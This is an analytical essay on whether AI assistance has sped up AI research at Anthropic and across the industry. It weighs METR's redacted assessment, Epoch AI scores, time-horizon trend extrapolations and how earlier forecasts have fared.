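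Outsiders can partly examine the 1.9, which is a measurement, but they can't check the 80%, which is a judgement by people who have seen evidence that the public hasn't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what limits research. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

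The cause of any speedup also matters for safety policy. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's policy has a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and Anthropic finds it plausible that AI caused the difference. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July.

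### How much help would researchers need?

Cotra also works out how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. A model's ability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to account for all of the extra progress. Let f be the share of normal progress that comes from better algorithms. To double the total, algorithmic progress must run

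1 + 1/f

times as fast as before. If f is 60%, that is about 2.7 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, with progress proportional to the square root of each. If compute stays the same, doubling algorithmic progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that researchers now need to work about ten times as fast. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at around twelve times, which is consistent with this, but their reports aren't measurements, and people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them.

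Output figures suggest a large effect but don't show that it is large enough. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, in a note whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, calculates from this that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive (Kwa (2026)). Under Cotra's assumptions, though, doubling labour speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of only about 1.4, and total progress by 1.25 to 1.35. *My picture of the present in AI* had earlier given a lower figure of 1.15 to 1.2, partly because engineering is only part of researchers' work.

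OpenAI's data make a tenfold effect at the company look less likely. Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's researchers use about ten times as many tokens as they did in July and change far more lines of code. But the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. If agents doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, one would expect a similar effect at OpenAI, whose models are not far behind. Experiment counts could miss some of the effect, though, because agents could help researchers choose better experiments instead of running more.

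### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

Much of Anthropic's estimated acceleration comes from a few high scores, starting with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after it. He thinks the scores of internal models rule this out. Including the newest ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

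A jump combined with a steeper slope fits as well. When dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. Assuming Mythos could not affect later models for ten weeks raised the ratio to 1.69. Both figures mean that progress sped up, but its rate fell well short of doubling.

The simplest explanation for a step is that the model was larger. Mythos began a new line of Claude models above Opus, until then Anthropic's largest, and a larger model can score higher even if researchers aren't finding better methods any faster. Scores can differ a lot between product lines at about the same time. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5 nearly 5 points above Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 12 days earlier. METR's finding about compute seems to count against this explanation, but dprkay suggests that METR may have ruled out faster growth in compute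 only as the cause of the steeper slope, in which case a single jump would still be possible.

A large model can also help smaller ones catch up by producing text for them to learn from. dprkay found that Opus models were improving at nearly 35 AECI points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The Opus models can't keep that up for long without overtaking the larger models, so part of their recent pace is probably temporary.

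Mythos can't have sped up its own development, and researchers need time to learn to use a better tool and then to train the next model. So if AI assistance explains Mythos, it must have come from earlier models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. That is possible, but it fits poorly with METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025. The scores also have wide error bars, and dprkay doesn't rule out that the whole pattern is noise.

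### Did each company speed up only once?

The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different explanation for the second speed-up in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. In this view, the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose pace roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models. OpenAI then led the field for long enough that its trend became the industry's. Anthropic's pace didn't change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025. Because Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, it then caught up and took the lead.

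nostalgebraist sees two companies that each sped up once, by about the same factor. The natural explanation is that Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. If the two speed-ups had separate causes that applied to everyone, each company should have sped up twice, and the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as in 2023. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because the agents of the time weren't good enough.

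Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Each figure below is the last model's score minus the first model's, divided by the time between them.

| Company | From | To | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1, December 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 11 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 12 |
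| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 16 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 22 |

These figures mostly support nostalgebraist. OpenAI's progress sped up sharply in 2024 and its pace hardly changed afterwards, while Anthropic's pace was steady until late 2025. OpenAI's pace much more than doubled, though partly because it had made so little progress in the year after GPT-4.

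However, this check is sensitive to the choice of models and to small errors in their scores. The size of Anthropic's speed-up depends on whether the last model is Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. For OpenAI, the table leaves out the more expensive Pro versions. Their scores rose by about 9 points a year from o3-pro to GPT-5 Pro, and by 21 points a year from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, which looks like a second speed-up. An error of 2 points at each end of an eight-month period can change the rate by as much as 6 points a year.

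METR's lower figure for all developers also fits this explanation. OpenAI's speed-up happened during METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, so the industry's baseline was already fast. Anthropic's baseline would then come from before its own speed-up, which alone would make its ratio higher. Revenue shows how a combined trend can change when the leader changes. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that OpenAI's revenue has grown 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold. Their combined growth rate has risen as Anthropic's share has grown, which would happen even if neither company's own rate changed.

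Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, at least seven months before its progress sped up, which is a difficulty for nostalgebraist. That model scored 7.5 points higher than the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which looks like the jump other companies made when they introduced reasoning, but Anthropic's next models improved slowly. To explain the delay, nostalgebraist has to assume that Anthropic used little reinforcement learning at first and much more later in the year. This is plausible, since OpenAI made a similar increase between o1 and o3, but Anthropic hasn't published the figures.

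Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks AI assistance has increased the labour going into research, but that some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier for a given amount of effort. One of the Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes also favours an explanation other than AI assistance. Readers can't tell whether it is reinforcement learning, because dprkay's quotation from METR's report reads "[redacted non-AI factor]".

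### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful figure would be the amount of reinforcement learning used to train each Claude model since early 2025. If it rose sharply before the autumn and scores rose with it, nostalgebraist's explanation would be much more plausible. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this if it refers to total compute, because when reinforcement learning is as small a share of the total as it was for o1, a company can increase it tenfold without much changing the compute trend. METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and may have had good reasons to reject this explanation, but Anthropic redacted those reasons.

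Other companies' scores could help identify the cause without any confidential data. OpenAI's researchers now rely heavily on agents too, so if AI assistance doubles the pace of progress, the scores of both its standard and Pro models should have started rising faster again by late 2026. If the cause is the late arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning, OpenAI's pace should stay about the same, and companies that adopt the method later should each speed up once. OpenAI's steep fall in pretraining loss complicates the test, because a much better base model could also raise its scores.

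Anthropic could test this more directly by training a model with its methods from autumn 2025 and the amount of reinforcement learning it uses today. If that model scored about as well as current ones, more reinforcement learning would explain most of the gain. If it scored far lower, newer methods would explain the rest. Anthropic could then study how many of those methods its researchers would have found without AI, by withholding agents from randomly chosen research projects and comparing how quickly researchers found improvements with and without them.

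Even these tests might not completely separate the causes, because coding agents can help write the automatically checked tasks that reinforcement learning needs. Anthropic could have increased its reinforcement learning in late 2025 partly because earlier Claude models had made these tasks easier to build.

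## Can the rate of progress be extrapolated?

Whether the recent speed-up will continue depends partly on its cause. If it came from rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base, progress should slow once that scaling ends. If AI systems are speeding up their own development, progress could get faster still. Many forecasters extend the trend line without trying to identify the cause.

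### Why a trend might or might not continue

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that AI models' time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. One trend line fits the whole period fairly well, even though developers went from GPT-2 to reasoning models running as agents. People who trust such trends expect this because they think that any one method eventually gives smaller gains, but researchers usually find another, as chip makers did through decades of Moore's law. On this view, reinforcement learning is just another such method, which kept the trend going while pretraining stalled.

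An observation by Ryan Greenblatt supports them. He wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, August 2025) that companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several models much bigger than GPT-4, but that no very large jump had followed.

Sceptics reply that a trend depends on several inputs, any of which can change. Suppose better methods provide 60% of progress and growing compute provides 40%, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months. If compute then grows half as fast, the doubling time rises to 4.4 months. If compute stops growing, it rises to 5.8 months, and probably more, because researchers also need compute to find better methods. Training compute has grown three- to fourfold a year, and keeping that up after about 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

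The two sides disagree about whether new inputs will arrive as old ones run out. They can still agree on all the past data, because a trend line looks the same either way until an input runs out.

### Four projections from one starting point

Suppose a model now has a time horizon of 16 hours. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after m months it will be

16 × 2^(m/d) hours.

The table compares two constant rates with a path that slows down and one that speeds up.

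| Path | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 52 hours | 172 hours |
| Slows steadily from 3.5-month to 7-month doublings over the first year, then stays there | 95 hours | 312 hours |
| Doubles every 3.5 months | 172 hours | 1,855 hours |
| First doubling takes 3.5 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the last | 253 hours | about 32,000 hours |

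At 40 hours a week, 172 hours is about a month of work, 1,855 hours is almost a year, and 32,000 hours is about 16 years.

The seven-month path assumes that whatever sped up progress after 2024 immediately stops helping. The slowing path assumes that it fades over a year. The 3.5-month path assumes that developers keep finding improvements as quickly as they did in 2024 and 2025, whether from reinforcement learning or something else. The last path assumes that better models make further improvement easier. It can't continue for 35 months, because it would require infinitely many doublings in that time.

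### How well do forecasters know the past rate?

The estimated rate depends on the starting year. METR's January 2026 figures give a doubling time of 196 days for the whole record, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At those rates, a time horizon of 16 hours would grow to about 58, 111 or 278 hours in a year. The estimate for models since 2023 also has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, which would give about 170 hours at the faster rate and 77 at the slower one.

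The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of progress. When METR enlarged its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks, GPT-4's time horizon fell by up to 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%. The change in tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had measured human completion times, and METR estimated the rest.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.5 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress, so such an error matters much less for a two-year forecast than the choice between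 the two rates. The rate itself could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, who finish faster, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are.

*How to game the METR plot* objects instead that only about 14 tasks covered a key part of the original scale, most of them in cybersecurity and machine learning. The suite's public documentation describes these tasks, so companies could train on similar ones, and OpenAI has openly worked on these skills. If companies did train this way, the trend line partly reflects how hard they tried to improve at such tasks, and it could flatten when they turn to something else.

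### The catch-up argument

The most specific reason to expect a slowdown is that reinforcement learning started as a small share of training compute. A company can raise that share quickly and cheaply at first, but once reinforcement learning is a large part of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

Suppose pretraining compute grows 3.5-fold a year, and in one year reinforcement learning compute rises from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning compute then grows 35-fold that year. Once its share stops rising, it grows 3.5-fold a year. If every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds the same amount of ability, the yearly gain from reinforcement learning drops by about 65%.

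Progress would then return to roughly its old rate, but from a higher level. Two years of 3.5-month doublings make the time horizon about 11 times as long as two years of seven-month doublings would. This lead equals two years of progress at the old rate, and the models would keep it after the slowdown.

People who made this argument in early 2026 expected progress to slow during 2026 and return to seven-month doublings in 2027. So far the data don't show a slowdown. METR's figures rose from 3.6 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every three and a half months. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's standard models improved about as fast in the year after GPT-5 as in the months before it, and Anthropic's models began improving faster.

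The argument could still be right about reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply in 2026, and the gains from better base models may have made up for smaller gains from reinforcement learning. More pretraining also lowers reinforcement learning's share of compute, so that share has room to grow again. Anthropic may have started its large-scale reinforcement learning late, in which case its catch-up would end later. A general slowdown in 2027 would fit the argument, but no one could tell whether reinforcement learning was the cause unless the companies published their compute shares.

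### The argument that progress compounds

Ajeya Cotra argues the opposite. She estimates that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive to have doubled the company's progress, partly because algorithms improve only with the square root of labour.

She then says that if better models raise this factor further, each improvement will speed up the work that produces the next one. She says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

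A toy calculation shows how the time could be so short. Let u be the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' labour. If algorithms provide 60% of normal progress and improve with the square root of labour, the overall pace compared with normal is

0.4 + 0.6√u.

With u = 10, the pace is 2.3 times normal. Suppose every two years' worth of normal progress multiplies u by ten. This is roughly what happened at Anthropic in the past year, if its staff are right about their own speed-up. The next two years' worth of progress then takes 6.6 months, the two years' worth after that takes 2.3 months, and the next takes about three weeks. Continued indefinitely, this would fit unlimited progress into ten months in total. The calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which could slow progress a great deal.

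The tenfold starting figure is also sensitive to error, because the labour estimate comes from squaring the speed-up in algorithmic progress, which magnifies any mistake. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's true pace were 1.3 times the old one. That would require algorithms to improve only 1.5 times as fast and labour to be only about 2.3 times as productive.

A survey at OpenAI also suggests a smaller effect. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that the median of 101 respondents would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the remaining 60% could do the whole team's work with agents, the uplift would be about 1.7-fold. The question was hypothetical, people may be reluctant to give up colleagues, and the results may not apply to Anthropic, but a tenfold uplift should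 have produced a more extreme answer.

The need to run experiments could also limit progress. If extra labour can at most triple the rate of algorithmic progress while compute stays fixed, the overall pace can't exceed 0.4 + 0.6 × 3, or 2.2 times normal. A company near that limit would look today much like one whose progress is about to accelerate without limit. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

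Davidson therefore thinks the METR report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. Progress has already roughly doubled without compute limiting it, which he thinks rules out the strongest bottleneck theories but not a bottleneck that appears later. He adds that some better algorithms may work only in larger models, in which case researchers couldn't find or use them without more training compute, however fast they worked.

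The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating tasks speeds up progress as much as people expect. AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, but they release products only moderately faster, and it's unclear how much their users have gained. He expects people to keep doing the work that falls between tasks and that nobody can specify well enough to delegate. He adds that individual scientists have become more productive while scientific progress as a whole has slowed by most measures.

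How well AI systems make research judgements will affect who is right. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. OpenAI's researchers also criticised their agents' judgement. The researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, released later that year. If agents keep contributing ideas like these, the human bottleneck Narayanan describes may not last.

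### How forecasts have done

METR's figures allow a simple test of both constant rates. Each row of the table projects one model's measured horizon forward to the release date of a later model.

| From | To | At 7-month doublings | At 3.5-month doublings | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 1 hour | 18 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 5.9 hours | 5.3 hours |
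| GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 6.5 hours | 11.7 hours | about 12 hours |

Over the longest period, both rates were badly wrong, in opposite directions. The faster rate was much more accurate from 2025 onwards, but it is based largely on models from 2024 and 2025, so only the last result is close to a real test. In Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves, those that allowed for faster progress after reasoning models arrived also did better, though the comparison mainly tested forecasts six months ahead.

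Forecasters have also made mistakes in both directions. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached only about 2.3 hours by METR's measurements at the time. He then lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and predicted that horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years.

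Starting from GPT-5, that rate gives a horizon of 4.8 hours by February 2026, or 7.5 hours using METR's revised figure for GPT-5. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so his forecast was probably too slow, but not clearly so. The forecast runs until about the end of 2027, when he expected two-week horizons. He gave only a 25% chance that models would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, which he calculated would require horizons to double every 96 days. METR later estimated that horizons had doubled slightly faster than that for models since 2024.

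Cotra published a forecast in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she had been much too conservative. She also warned that the benchmark was nearly saturated, so it may never be possible to score her forecast precisely.

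The best-known forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. Its predictions have had mixed results. It predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by mid-2025, but the best score by then was about 75%. However, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the use of AI now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a level reached five months earlier than in the scenario. This calculation attributes 80% of METR's estimated speed-up to AI, and both the 80% share and METR's estimate are uncertain.

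The project's newer forecasting model did worse. In August 2026, even in its most aggressive version, the probability of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November was below 4%. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If METR is right about Anthropic, both forecasts were much too low, although Greenblatt's would be right if the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range.

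Lifland and colleagues then forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The date depended on what they extended:

- Self-reported labour uplift gives mid-2028.
- Anthropic's record of how much of its research Claude leads gives late 2027.
- The recent improvement in AI systems' research judgement gives July or September 2027.
- Their August model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate for November, gives February 2027. Runs that also match a smaller speed-up in May give a later date.

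The dates are fairly close, but most of the methods use data from Anthropic or METR's assessment of it, so they could share an error. Lifland and colleagues also couldn't work out why their August model had failed, so it's hard to know whether restricting it to matching runs fixes the problem.

### Benchmark horizons and real research tasks

Ramez Naam argues that forecasts like these start from the wrong data. Companies have begun to publish how often agents complete tasks from their own researchers, and the results are much lower than benchmark horizons suggest. At an 80% success rate, the gap is 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. AI 2027's projected horizons were more than 110 times as long as those at either company.

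Naam also calculates that the frontier as a whole had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare one model with another, while these compare the frontier trend with the particular models the two companies were using.

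OpenAI's published success rates provide a rough check. They measure the share of tasks that agents finished without human help, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by estimated human effort, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Two points are enough to fit METR's curve, so a time horizon can be calculated from the two groups, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their assumed midpoints.

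| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2- to 4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4- to 8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon in October is close to Naam's figure. It had hardly grown since March, which also fits his claim that real tasks are falling further behind the forecasts. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold over the same period. That is a doubling about every five months, which is between the slow and fast rates in the earlier projections. So Naam's conclusion about growth depends a lot on the success rate he chose. The 80% figures are also less reliable, because they lie far outside the range of tasks in the table.

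The task mix also changed. Researchers may have learned which tasks agents handle well, which would raise the success rate even if the models had not improved. They may also have started giving them harder tasks, which would lower the rate.

There are several replies to Naam, some of which he discusses. One is that some real tasks are impossible, because an idea doesn't work or the agent lacks access to something it needs. If a tenth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon for the rest would be about 26 minutes. If a quarter were, it would be almost an hour, which would still close only part of the 33-fold gap.

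METR and OpenAI also measure human time differently. METR averages the times of people who completed a task, and many of them had never seen the code before. A researcher at OpenAI who works on the same code every day might need far less time, so one task could count as several hours in METR's suite and one hour in OpenAI's data. It is unknown how much of the gap this explains.

A gap of this size between two kinds of work isn't unusual. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks. Results also vary widely within AI research, where OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. That 54-point gap is much larger than the 11-point gap between two- to four-hour tasks and four-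 to eight-hour tasks, so task length is a poor guide to what these agents can do.

Another possible reply is that Anthropic is further ahead, but its estimate uses a looser standard than OpenAI's. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" there means doing most of a task under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. OpenAI's count excludes any task that needed help. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention, according to The Rundown AI. Naam wants Anthropic to publish figures like OpenAI's, which would allow a direct comparison.

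Extrapolation is still possible under his critique, but the date at which a projected ability becomes useful changes. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so agents would manage real research tasks a year and a half later than benchmark tasks at the fast rate, and almost three years later at the slow one. If the gap keeps widening, the delay will grow too, and OpenAI's agents would take much longer to become dependable at the 80% level than the benchmark trend suggests.
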